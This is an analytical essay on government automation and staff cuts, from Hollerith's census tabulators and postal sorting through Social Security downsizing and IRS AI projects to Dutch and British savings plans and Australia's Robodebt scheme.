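The engineer Herman Hollerith offered a solution in which a machine did the counting. Clerks punched a card for each person, and the position of each hole recorded a fact about that person. They then fed the cards one by one into an electric reader, where each hole closed a circuit and moved a dial forward by one.

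Machines took over the tallying in the 1890 US census but created a new clerical job, punching a card for each person. A clerk punched about 500 cards a day, according to the Census Bureau's *From Tally Marks to Modern Computers* (2012). At that rate, cards for the country's roughly 63 million people took about 126,000 working days, or a year's work for more than 400 clerks.

The office finished months early and far under budget. WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) gives estimates of the time saved that range from six weeks to three years, and puts the saving on processing at $5 million. The $5 million must be relative to the cost of a hand count in 1890, because the whole 1880 census cost less than $6 million.

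The office's staff roughly doubled despite the machines, peaking at about 3,100 compared with about 1,500 for the 1880 census, while the population grew by only a quarter. The government wanted more statistics, and by December 1891 the office had published ten times as much as at the same point a decade earlier.

The deadline is therefore a better explanation than the cost of clerks for why the office adopted the machines. Cost mattered more once the office depended on the machines. Hollerith charged so much rent for them in 1900 that the Census Bureau, by then a permanent agency, built its own for the 1910 census.

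### Sorting the mail

Labour has made up close to 80% of the US Postal Service's costs throughout its history, according to the Lexington Institute's *Postal Reform Should Reduce Cost of Postal Labor Force*. At that share, a manager could save 10% of total costs by cutting labour by an eighth or by halving all other spending.

In 1968 a presidential commission led by Frederick Kappel, a former head of AT&T, proposed turning the Post Office from a government department into a state-owned corporation. President Johnson said the commission's recommendations would improve service, end the postal deficit and give employees better careers and working conditions, so cost was one motive among several.

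The Post Office also had to centralise before machines could help much. Thousands of independent post offices each collected, sorted and dispatched their own mail, and GAO found that this kept the department from making full use of machines that already existed.

Operators of 1970s letter-sorting machines read the address on each passing letter and typed a code that sent it to a bin. A letter arrived about every second, which left little time to decipher bad handwriting. By the mid-1970s the machines sorted about 60% of letters. In a test at three post offices, GAO found that about 7% of outgoing mail went to the wrong place, and it considered such errors a significant cause of delays.

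The Postal Service cut staff before machines could replace them. According to Fortune's *What the Postal Service can't deliver*, the cuts weakened the old way of sorting, and the Christmas mail then overwhelmed the system. The head of the Postal Service told managers to put service first. Conditions improved as they hired more workers and more machines came into use, but costs rose again.

According to GAO, an average first-class letter took 1.5 days to arrive in 1969, as long as 2 days just after the reorganisation, and 1.58 days in 1977. GAO thought the 1977 figure respectable after two severe winters, but delivery was no faster than before the reorganisation.

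In the long run, the number of postal employees fell while the volume of mail grew. Each worker handled more mail, but rising pay absorbed the savings, as in Baumol's factories. The postal commentator Leo Raymond notes that labour's share of costs hardly changed despite billions of dollars spent on automation.

In 1981, GAO's *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* forecast that the postal workforce could shrink significantly by 2000. The report gave more weight to electronic mail, which would leave fewer letters to sort, than to mechanisation.

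### Officials who use their judgement

Sorting a letter has one correct result, but two careful officials can disagree about how to decide a benefit claim. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, examines public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal with citizens directly and have considerable freedom in how they treat them.

These officials usually have more cases than they have time for, so they ration their attention. They make people wait, treat cases by routine, or put off work that their managers don't measure. Lipsky argued that such habits effectively become public policy, because they determine what citizens receive. He wrote that policy is made in "crowded offices and daily encounters" as well as in parliaments and ministries.

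Discretion can make decisions more humane or more arbitrary. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials used to award student grants. The officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

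Lipsky's account implies that staff cuts in such an office may not show up in its statistics, because the remaining officials can neglect other work to keep up with the work that managers count.

### Social Security cut staff first

In 1982 the US Social Security Administration, which pays old-age pensions and disability benefits, began a five-year, $479 million plan to modernise its computer systems because it feared that the old ones would fail. Congress had passed 15 laws changing the agency's main programmes between 1972 and 1981, and programmers had patched the software each time without properly documenting the changes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Social Security Administration and Information Technology* (1986) attributes the agency's computer problems to its growing workload and repeatedly patched software, rather than to the age of the machines.

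The Grace Commission, a panel that President Reagan had asked to find savings in government, recommended abolishing 17,000 Social Security posts and closing more than 800 field offices, according to a 1985 hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging. In 1985, on instructions from the White House budget office, the Social Security Administration announced that it would cut 17,006 posts, or 21% of its staff, by 1990. The two numbers are so close that the agency probably started with the total and then looked for ways to reach it.

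GAO's *Social Security* (1986) lists where the savings were supposed to come from and how each part stood in March 1986.

| Source of savings | Posts | Position in March 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| New computer system for claims | 5,325 | Terminals delayed by 14 months |
| Changes in the 1985 and 1986 budgets | 3,602 | Savings in 1985 were 24% below forecast |
| Similar changes in later years | 3,279 | No specific projects for 1988–90 |
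| Reorganising field offices | 2,000 | Dropped from the plan |
| Fewer support staff | 1,200 | Agency still studying what they did |
| Local offices approving nearly all claims | 1,000 | Forecast reduced to about 400 |
| Contracting out or improving some activities | 600 | Reviews due to finish in 1988 |

The agency kept its target for cuts after some of the reasons for them disappeared. About half of the planned savings depended at least partly on automation. By early 1987 the agency had cut about 4,500 posts, mainly by not replacing people who left. It credited computer improvements with saving only about 760 years of work in 1985 and 1986. GAO's *ADP Systems* (1987) found that the software was three years behind schedule, although the agency had spent more than $400 million on modernisation.

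According to Dayen (2025), the agency would have found it difficult to wait for the computers before cutting staff, because the savings on staff were paying for them. Congress added 1,000 posts in December 1985, but three months later an automatic cut under a new deficit law forced the agency to give up 1,180.

Early trials suggested that the new system could replace some staff. At two pilot offices, the workload of the technicians who checked and coded claims fell by about 40%. But the officials who interviewed claimants now had to type in the answers themselves. Their time per claim fell by 24% in Baltimore and rose by 18% in York, Pennsylvania.

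The agency completed the 21% cut on time and saved $1.9 billion over six years, according to GAO's *Social Security Downsizing* (1991), but the software was still unfinished. In 1989 the agency expected to finish redesigning its retirement system by 1992, two years after the last planned cuts, according to GAO's *ADP Systems* (1989).

### What the service figures missed

At first the agency's figures showed little sign of harm. In 1985 it paid 99.2% of retirement benefits accurately, the same as the year before. It processed retirement claims in 21 days, down from 23, and disability claims in 66, down from 71. At the end of the downsizing, GAO found that payments were still accurate and clients still satisfied, but processing times and backlogs had grown, morale had fallen and the new national telephone line had problems.

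In 1985 the agency didn't systematically measure waiting times at its offices, and it had little idea how many of the 45 million calls a year got a busy signal. Field office staff and union representatives told GAO that people waited longer and had to do more of the work themselves. They also said that the agency gave fewer talks to senior citizens and that staff left some work undone to concentrate on the most visible tasks. They couldn't give GAO specific evidence, but Lipsky would expect overstretched officials to behave this way.

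Dayen describes better evidence from forty years later, a 2025 study by Sydney Gordon, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine. The agency mostly let people leave without replacing them, so some offices lost many more staff than others, and Gordon could compare enrolment across counties. When a county's field offices lost 10% of their staff, enrolment fell by about 0.06% for ordinary Social Security and 0.32% for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled.

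Gordon estimated that 79,027 eligible people missed out on benefits between 1985 and 1990. That is few compared with the 39 million people on Social Security in 1990, but 31,742 of those who missed out would have received the benefit for the poor. Gordon adjusted for population growth and unemployment, but the estimate assumes that offices didn't lose staff for other reasons that also reduced enrolment. Payment accuracy could not measure this harm because it covers only people the agency pays.

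### Dropping the second official

The plan also removed human checks on individual claims. Previously, one official interviewed the claimant, a technician reviewed the form for errors, and a clerk typed it into the computer. Under the new system, the interviewer would type in the answers and the computer would check them on the spot. A program can reliably spot a missing date but can't detect whether the interviewer misunderstood the claimant.

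The agency dropped another check without waiting for the software. Until December 1985, local offices could approve about 85% of retirement and survivors' claims and sent the rest to a specialist at a service centre. The agency then let them approve almost all of them. It expected the change to save about 400 years of work but, for a transitional period, to add about $1 million a year in overpayments and $1.1 million a year in underpayments.

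The change probably made financial sense. At $25,000 a person, 400 staff cost $10 million a year, far more than the errors were expected to cost. But the savings went to the agency, while claimants bore the underpayments. GAO's *Social Security* (1988) reports that the accuracy of retirement claims processing fell between December 1986 and December 1987, and that the agency attributed this to the field offices' new role.

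### From officials to software designers

Bovens and Zouridis describe how officials' discretion can change as computers take over more of a case. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials judge each case and use computers mainly to keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they enter facts into a program that largely determines the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles ordinary cases from beginning to end, and the remaining staff design or manage it, answer questions, or deal with complaints.

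The Dutch student grants office automated its decisions in stages over about thirty years. It installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print decisions. To automate one step, the office had to standardise the steps before it, so officials gradually lost their discretion. By the early 1980s they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks only typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. From the late 1990s students increasingly entered the information themselves.

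Dutch traffic fines changed much faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge decided disputed cases. Then the government moved minor offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a central computer system. Cameras now recorded speeding, and the computer sent out standard fines. A driver could once get a fine reduced by proving that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

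Discretion moved to the people who wrote the software, because a designer has to decide what a vague legal term means before the program can apply it. For example, the designers of the student grants system built in one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which a court later rejected. A mistaken rule in the software harms everyone it applies to, not just the people who deal with one unfair caseworker, but a court or parliament can also correct it for everyone at once.

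Software can improve decisions too. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred when the software covered only part of a decision, because officials relied too much on the software. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspect that a screen-level bureaucracy may be worse than either alternative. Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles and concluded that computers can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services but weaken professional and relational ones.

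Bovens and Zouridis apply the theory to what they call "decision-making factories", which process thousands of cases under detailed laws, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

### Cost and the other causes

Rising pay affects every office, so it can't explain why some automated long before others. Bovens and Zouridis point to three conditions that favour automation: many similar cases, central control, and laws that a programmer can write as "if this, then that". Managers who want efficiency also help, but they need the support of lawyers and system designers.

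These conditions fit the American cases well. The census had tens of millions of identical forms in one office. The Post Office had the volume but lacked central control, and it made poor use of machines until it reorganised. Social Security had central computers and detailed rules for pensions. Judging whether someone was too disabled to work was much harder to automate, and the agency left it to state officials.

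A deadline pushed the Census Office towards a machine that worked, but a deadline could also push an unprepared agency towards a system that worked badly. In 1972 Congress gave Social Security 14 months to prepare for Supplemental Security Income. The agency introduced a new telecommunications system with only one or two terminals per office, which became a bottleneck. People queued for hours before staff told them to come back another day.

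Uniform treatment mattered most in the Netherlands, where a grant had depended partly on which official handled the application. Growing numbers of applicants also encouraged standard rules. These rules made decisions both more equal and cheaper to process, so the two motives are hard to separate.

Cost explains the timing and size of staff cuts better than it explains the decision to automate. Social Security planned its new computers before it had a target of cutting 17,006 posts, and the Post Office had reasons to mechanise besides its deficit. But budget pressure made both agencies cut staff before the machines could do the work. The Census Office, which had a deadline instead of a savings target, hired more people.

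### What people still did

Automation still left many cases for staff to handle. Social Security staff processed about 6 million transactions by hand in 1986, and GAO found that correcting an inaccurate earnings record often took a year or more. Officials still handled objections to decisions made by the fully automated Dutch systems, but the agency that collected traffic fines at first didn't print its telephone number on the fines.

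Fewer local offices closed than the Grace Commission had wanted. Social Security had reviewed 228 of them by February 1986 without closing any, although it closed the part-time contact stations it ran elsewhere. In 1990 Congress required the agency to keep telephone access to local offices at its 1989 level. GAO's *Telephone Access to Local Field Offices* found that by 1991 some offices had fewer telephone lines and fewer staff to answer them.

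Appeals were the most important human check to survive, and they mattered even when people had made the original decisions. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration ordered a rapid review of disability benefits, and officials stopped paying about 500,000 people. About two-thirds eventually got their benefits back, many after a hearing before an administrative law judge. Courts could also reverse these decisions, but claimants had to know they could appeal and have enough money to live on while they waited.

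Social Security also cut staff in its hearings office, which handles appeals, by 6.7% in 1985. Staff fell by 2.4% in the regional and field offices and grew by 4.1% in the department that ran the computers. The agency expected fewer appeals because the government had suspended the disability reviews, so a smaller hearings office was reasonable at first. GAO's *Social Security* (1987) found that hearings were taking longer by 1987, partly because requests had increased again while staff numbers had fallen.

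## Do tight budgets speed up automation, and does it save money?

Social Security and the Post Office both cut staff before their machines could take over the work. Both agencies had a strong reason to automate but were short of the money and people to do it well. Budget pressure could therefore speed up automation or slow it down, and researchers have argued for both views.

### Scarcity and slack

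Some argue that tight budgets force agencies to innovate. An agency that has lost a tenth of its budget has to find cheaper methods. Its managers take more risks, and staff and unions may accept changes they would otherwise fight.

Others argue that innovation needs organisational slack, meaning more money and staff than current work requires. Richard Cyert and James March developed the idea of slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). For example, a permit office might have 100 officials who each decide 1,000 cases a year. A new tool would eventually do the work of ten of them, but ten officials would first have to spend a year cleaning up old records, training colleagues and testing the results. An office with spare staff could assign ten people to the project, but if everyone was already busy, 10,000 applications would go undecided that year. Few managers would accept that backlog,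 even if the tool made up for the lost work a year later.

Both views may be partly right, because scarcity affects how much an agency wants to change and slack affects whether it can. *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and found that those with a moderate amount of slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal. Too little slack left no room to experiment, and too much made managers lax about weak projects.

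Governments sometimes innovate because they are short of money. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry (1990) found that American states in poor fiscal health were more likely to adopt a lottery. But a lottery costs little to set up and brings in money quickly, while software has to be paid for before it saves any money, and it may never save any.

Studies of digital tools mostly suggest that governments with spare money and staff adopt them faster. *The Evolution of E-Government among Municipalities* (Moon, 2002) used a survey of nearly 1,500 American local governments. Larger governments were further ahead in adopting e-government, and many respondents named a lack of money and technical staff as obstacles. AI seems to face the same obstacles. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed 200 government uses of AI and attributed slow adoption in some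 areas to skills shortages, poor access to data, costs and old IT systems, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026).

These studies are weak tests, though. Large cities have more cases to automate as well as more money, and a manager who has not finished a project will naturally blame the budget. A better test would follow one agency whose budget rose and fell for reasons unrelated to its use of technology.

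### The IRS gains money and loses it

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, comes close to providing that test. In August 2022 Congress gave it about $79.4 billion in extra funding to spend by 2031. Later laws withdrew or blocked about two-thirds of this, leaving $25.9 billion.

The IRS's use of AI grew as its funding did. According to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the IRS listed 10 AI projects in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Some of that growth came from late reporting and changing definitions. But projects meant to make internal work more efficient rose from 3 in 2017 to 23 in 2023 and 59 in 2025, and GAO notes the increase coincided with the new funding.

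The new administration offered federal employees pay until the end of September 2025, or slightly longer, if they agreed to resign. Between January 2025 and January 2026, 31,273 employees left the IRS, about 30% of its workforce, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). New hires reduced the net loss to 28%.

Officials expected technology to make up for some of this. In May 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said smarter IT and "this AI boom" could enhance tax collections. He also said the government had cut $2 billion from the IRS's technology budget without disruption, according to The Star's *Bessent says $2 billion cut from IRS technology budget without disruptions* (2025). In August the Treasury's chief information officer ordered all the department's IT organisations to start using approved AI tools immediately.

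By then the IRS had lost many of the people who could have done this. GAO's auditors found the following losses between January and June 2025:

- The research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. Most of the 63 had designed, built or overseen AI projects.
- The team that governs the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its capacity, counting both employees and contractors.
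- A team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and two support contracts. It paused or stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects, and by February 2026 the IRS had disbanded it.
- The procurement office lost over 40% of its staff in about a month, although roughly 80% of AI projects involved a contractor.

The IRS could not easily replace the AI experts it lost, because it was under a hiring freeze and a government-wide rule allowed one new hire for every four departures. Some of those experts were recent recruits, whom the administration had dismissed first because probationary employees are easier to remove. The IRS later rehired some of them, but others had found jobs elsewhere.

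Staff cuts can also make finished AI less useful. One model ranks tax returns by how much they deserve an audit, but an official told GAO that the IRS might never use it because the agency might not have the staff to do the audits. Fewer audits also give the IRS less data on which returns were wrong, which it needs to retrain its models. Auditors and this kind of software are complements, meaning that losing one reduces the value of the other, while the promise that AI would make up for lost staff depends on their being substitutes.

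One argument for the cuts is that the IRS had too much slack, and that an agency with less money might choose its projects more carefully. Five of its business units were running at least six separate projects to extract data from paper forms, with different suppliers. More than a quarter of the entries in its AI inventory lacked an explanation of how the project would help the agency. Bessent told lawmakers that an IT modernisation project was 30 years behind schedule and might have wasted up to $50 billion, according to Thomson Reuters' *Bessent discusses vision for IRS tax reform with lawmakers*.

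But the IRS does not seem to have chosen its project cuts carefully. It cancelled the contract for a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it, and users told GAO that the tool had advantages over the remaining one. It renewed another contract, for a platform that supports several AI projects, for only six months at a time, and staff had to justify each renewal. It also retired both of its tools for rewriting decades-old computer code, although it had expected such tools to reduce the number of specialists it needed.

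The IRS case therefore favours the slack theory. The IRS got money and staff before it started the projects, and many projects stopped when the staff left. Budget pressure did lead to more orders and plans to use AI, as the scarcity theory predicts.

### Who checks the tax software?

Most of the AI the IRS uses to catch fraud and errors gives a return a risk score, and an official decides whether to investigate. GAO found two exceptions that act without prior human review. One holds back a refund when a return shows signs of identity theft, and an employee then decides whether to release it. The other determines whether taxpayers get relief if the IRS had earlier flagged their accounts as at risk of identity theft.

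The staff cuts weakened checks on the systems as a whole. In early 2025 the governance team stopped reviewing the quality of inventory entries because it no longer had enough people. In May it began accepting entries with little more than a project's name, contacts and business unit. GAO found problems in 62 entries.

Tight budgets were only part of the cause. A shortage of staff ended one check on the IRS's use of AI, but a policy change suspended another. In March 2025 the IRS stopped its central reviews of AI projects, which had included risk assessments, and left oversight to each business unit. According to GAO, it did so because federal guidance was changing. In February 2026 it restored central review for projects with a large effect on people's rights or safety, although it had not replaced the lost staff.

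### Did the technology make up for the staff?

The 2026 US tax filing season went better than many had feared. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026), Erin Collins, the IRS's internal ombudsman, credited the agency's technology as a main reason. The IRS processed about 139 million individual returns. About 98% of them arrived electronically, and about 98% of refunds went straight into bank accounts. Most of this technology is much older than the current wave of AI, but the season shows that an agency can lose many employees without its routine work collapsing.

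People with unusual problems fared worse. The table also includes enforcement, where the IRS lost many of its auditors.

| Measure | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff | 27,217 (September 2024) | 17,517 (January 2026) |
| Revenue from audits | $10 billion (fiscal 2024) | $6.5 billion (fiscal 2025) |
| All enforcement revenue | $98.7 billion (fiscal 2024) | $93.8 billion (fiscal 2025) |
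| Share of filing-season calls that a person answered | 25% (2025) | 21% (2026) |
| Average time on hold | 8 minutes (2025) | 14 minutes (2026) |

Some of the fall in answered calls was deliberate. Collins and others had advised the IRS to lower its telephone targets slightly so that staff could deal with more letters, and she thought this had helped many taxpayers. But the worst results were on other lines. During the season, filters in the IRS's software, which could stop a refund instantly, suspended more than 14 million returns for review. Taxpayers whose returns look like identity theft have to call a special line and prove to a person who they are before their refund is released, and staff answered only 19% of those calls.

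The IRS had also planned to reduce the labour of processing paper. Bessent said this work had cost about $450 million and taken nearly 6,500 full-time staff in a year, and he expected more automation to cut the cost to $20 million a year by 2029. But Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts* (2025) reported that the scanning project meant to offset some of the staff losses was already behind schedule. The functions that run the filing season had lost 17% to 19% of their staff. In February 2026 the IRS ordered 1,173 employees from other units to help with taxpayer services, mostly as telephone staff. More than half were in senior grades, so the IRS was paying specialists and managers to do junior work.

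### What the IRS saved

The IRS is unusual because its staff bring in money. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audit revenue fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026) reports that the IRS expects to save $777 million by cutting another 4,875 posts in 2027, or about $159,000 a post. At that rate, losing the 7,600 audit and collection staff who left during fiscal 2025 would save about $1.2 billion a year, roughly a third of the fall in audit revenue. The saving in 2025 was smaller because many of those who resigned stayed on the payroll until the end of the fiscal year.

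The comparison exaggerates the loss, however, because audit revenue had jumped by 41% in 2024. The cuts partly reversed a recent expansion, leaving the IRS with about as many audit and collection staff at the end of fiscal 2025 as at the end of fiscal 2023. Audits brought in about 8% less than in fiscal 2023. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*, reports that the inspector general considers the agency's headcount consistent with historical levels, though many experienced people left quickly.

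Total enforcement revenue was still higher in 2025 than in 2023, mainly because the IRS had resumed automatic letters to people who owed money, which it had paused at times during the pandemic, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* (2026). Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue had risen by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* (2026). Simple automation can therefore bring in a lot of money with few people. But it works best for debts that the IRS already knows about, while auditors look for tax that people have not declared. The IRS opened 30% fewer audits of individuals in 2025, and because audits can take years, much of the resulting revenue loss has yet to appear.

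The IRS says in its 2027 budget request that it could not sustain its performance with fewer people unless it modernised. But it is also reconsidering its modernisation plans, because it expects the extra money from 2022 to run out in fiscal 2028.

### The wider federal cuts

The IRS was one of the harder-hit agencies in a much larger reduction in federal staff. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that 22 large federal agencies together lost nearly 256,000 staff, or 11%, between December 2024 and January 2026. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined.

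The differences in staff losses between departments have more to do with politics than with what AI could do. The Department of Education lost 46% of its staff, while the Department of Homeland Security lost less than 1%. Homeland Security screens travellers and processes huge numbers of immigration applications, so it should have at least as much work that software could take over, but the administration exempted immigration enforcement and national security from the hiring freeze.

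About 83% of the people who left retired or resigned, and only 2% lost their jobs in formal layoffs. In 2025, the agencies offered large numbers of employees an incentive to leave and then had to manage with whoever stayed. An agency replacing people with software would instead identify the tasks, install the software and then abolish the posts. The IRS invited back 1,262 of the people who had accepted its offers to leave, and 422 had returned by January 2026.

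The Social Security Administration, which cut 21% of its staff in the 1980s, lost another 14% in this round and hired only 91 people all year.

Saving money was one of several aims. If the administration had cared only about the deficit, it would probably not have let a third of the IRS's revenue agents leave. A belief in smaller government explains that choice better. The agencies still faced fiscal pressure, because they had to do roughly the same work with fewer people.

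### Dutch savings without an AI plan

The Dutch government, which plans to cut 25,000 jobs, has also set its savings targets before deciding how AI will contribute. It wants to save €901 million in 2027, rising to €3.49 billion a year in 2035. Its goals for AI are due in the first quarter of 2027, after the first year of savings has begun. The cabinet has not said how many of the jobs AI will replace, according to EconoTimes.

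*Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026) reports that parliament has passed non-binding motions asking for a 20% rise in government productivity through AI. If officials became 20% more productive, the state could do the same work with about 17% fewer of them. That is nearly 27,000 of the 160,016 full-time posts, slightly more than the cabinet's whole planned cut.

The government's own review is much more cautious. It caps the general efficiency gain at 0.5% a year, which would provide only about a third of the savings needed. Ministers would have to find the rest by changing or ending some of what the government does. The review also found that earlier digital projects had not cut staff and costs as expected. New duties, demand for extra capacity and the use of contractors absorbed some of the gains.

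Recent Dutch experience supports this caution. The previous cabinet set a savings target, and the present one added another, which rises to €1.4 billion a year from 2030, according to a paper in the state's official publications, Officiële bekendmakingen (2026). The same paper reports that the number of staff still grew by 2% in 2025.

The cabinet may do better than its predecessors. Its cuts are spread over nine years, which leaves time to build tools, and it has warned that departures must not leave services understaffed. But a manager who must deliver savings in 2027 cannot wait for software that arrives in 2030. Leaving posts empty, ending temporary contracts and cutting outside advice will save money sooner.

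### British savings without a price for AI

In October 2026 the British Treasury announced £16 billion of efficiencies and savings, according to The Straits Times. The announcement mentioned AI in places but did not estimate how much AI would save. *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* (2026), a response to the plans from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, asks for more substance behind ambitious budget announcements.

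The British government may also be looking for savings in the wrong place. Bolton and Ainsley (2026), in *Government may need to rethink its search area in the hunt*, expect AI to save more in back offices than through chatbots for the public. Both work for Baringa, a consultancy with an interest in the answer, but their view is plausible because people with complicated problems will usually still need an official, even if a chatbot can tell them the opening hours.

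Some British public bodies lack the basic systems that AI would need. In February 2025 almost one in ten English health trusts still had no electronic patient records. As in the Dutch student grants office, the early work takes time and eliminates few jobs.

### How much time office assistants save

A French government trial gives a rough idea of how much time AI can save in ordinary desk work. The government tested a conversational assistant for ten months before offering it to all public sector workers in June 2026. The assistant cut writing time by about 12% and the time spent summarising documents by 16%, according to The Straits Times. At those rates, an official who spends two days a week writing and half a day summarising would save about 6% of the week, or a little over two hours.

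Britain's largest trial had a similar result. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's Copilot for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. But these were their own estimates, and people often misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its Copilot trial and found that staff liked the assistant and wrote summaries faster with it. However, they were slower and less accurate when using it to analyse spreadsheets, and the evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

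The most optimistic estimate, published by the Tony Blair Institute in 2024, is that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time, over three times the saving found in the two large trials. The institute's researchers had a language model judge which tasks AI could do, and critics objected to using AI to estimate its own usefulness. The method measures what might be possible if everything worked, and leaves out much of what happens in an office, such as checking the output or waiting for a colleague.

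The trials probably understate what newer systems can do. They tested assistants that draft or summarise on request, and an agent that could handle a whole file might save far more. But it would also leave officials a smaller part in each decision, so individual cases would get less human review.

Saving time also doesn't automatically save money. If each of 20 officials saves 6% of the day, the team could do without one person. In practice, they may use the time to clear a backlog, write longer memos or go home on time. A government only reduces its wage bill if it removes posts, and it has to pay for the software either way. Even if the Dutch state could convert all the time saved into job cuts, a 6% gain would account for fewer than 10,000 of its 25,000 cuts.

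The French government has ruled out using its assistant to replace civil servants. A tax officer with two extra hours a week can still answer more letters, but that benefit won't appear as a saving in the budget. Some of those hours may also go on work that AI creates, such as handling complaints that people write with chatbots.

### What happened to earlier savings

Governments have often promised cheaper administration. In *A Government That Worked Better and Cost Less?* (2015), Christopher Hood and Ruth Dixon tested such promises in British central government over about thirty years from the start of the 1980s. During that time, ministers repeatedly cut staff, hired private contractors and bought computers to make the state more efficient.

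The number of civil servants fell by about a third, but the government's reported running costs rose by about 40% after inflation. Much of the increase came from outsourcing, as the government paid companies to do work that civil servants had done. Complaints and legal challenges also rose steeply. Hood and Dixon concluded that government cost a bit more and worked a bit worse than before.

The same figures can be read more favourably. Total public spending roughly doubled over the period, so the government spent about 30% less on administration for every pound it paid out. Costs might also have risen faster without the reforms. The comparison is rough because departments kept changing how they classified their costs, which Hood and Dixon saw as a serious problem in itself.

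Headcount is no more reliable as a sign of lasting savings. Britain's civil service grew by a third after its low point in 2016, and Dutch central government added about 46,500 posts between 2018 and 2025. The Straits Times cites Marieke Blom, chief economist of the Dutch bank ING, as saying that hiring also rose after earlier civil service cuts. Some of this growth reflects new tasks and would have happened anyway, but the rest may come from governments rehiring for work that still had to be done. The IRS, for example, plans to cut 4,875 posts in 2027 but also to hire 1,132 people, partly to answer the telephone.

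## How do savings targets take people out of decisions?

The IRS and the Social Security Administration cut staff and hoped that software would make up for the lost workers. Other agencies have used software for checks that their staff never had time to do, and counted the benefits they expected to stop or recover as savings. This second approach can leave no person involved in a decision, even if nobody loses a job.

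Four welfare schemes, in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and New Zealand, removed people from decisions and failed badly enough that the authorities had to review them. None used the kind of AI that writes text. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model that learned from past cases, while the other three relied mainly on simple rules that an official could have applied with a calculator. Because all four are known failures, they can show how savings targets lead to people being removed from decisions, but not how often this happens.

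### Robodebt

In its May 2015 budget, the Australian government expected to save about A$1.7 billion over five years by tightening welfare checks. Much of this was to come from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The press later called the scheme Robodebt. The fullest account of it is the 2023 report of a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

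The welfare agency had long compared what claimants told it with what employers told the tax office. It found about 300,000 mismatches a year, but staff could investigate only about 20,000. A compliance officer would ask the claimant for payslips and could demand them from the employer. From 2016, an online system wrote to claimants asking them to explain the mismatch themselves. At its peak, it sent about 20,000 letters a week.

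If a claimant didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system worked out the debt from the tax office's annual income figure. It divided that figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. But Australian unemployment benefit depends on earnings in each fortnight, so this could create a debt where none existed.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year. Assume for simplicity that the benefit is A$520 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

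| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$520 | A$70 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,760 | A$910 |

The agency paid her A$6,760, so the system would calculate that she owed A$5,850. It could also add a 10% recovery fee, for a total of A$6,435. She owed nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings stay the same all year, but most people who claim unemployment benefit have just lost a job or are working irregular hours.

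Between 2015 and 2019 the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after learning of their debts. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Claimants began complaining publicly in late 2016. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method. The government did not stop relying on averages until November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case that legal aid lawyers had brought.

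The Australian government then refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the other debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in a class-action settlement and a further A$475 million in a second settlement in 2025. Even before the second settlement, the Royal Commission estimated the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it had saved.

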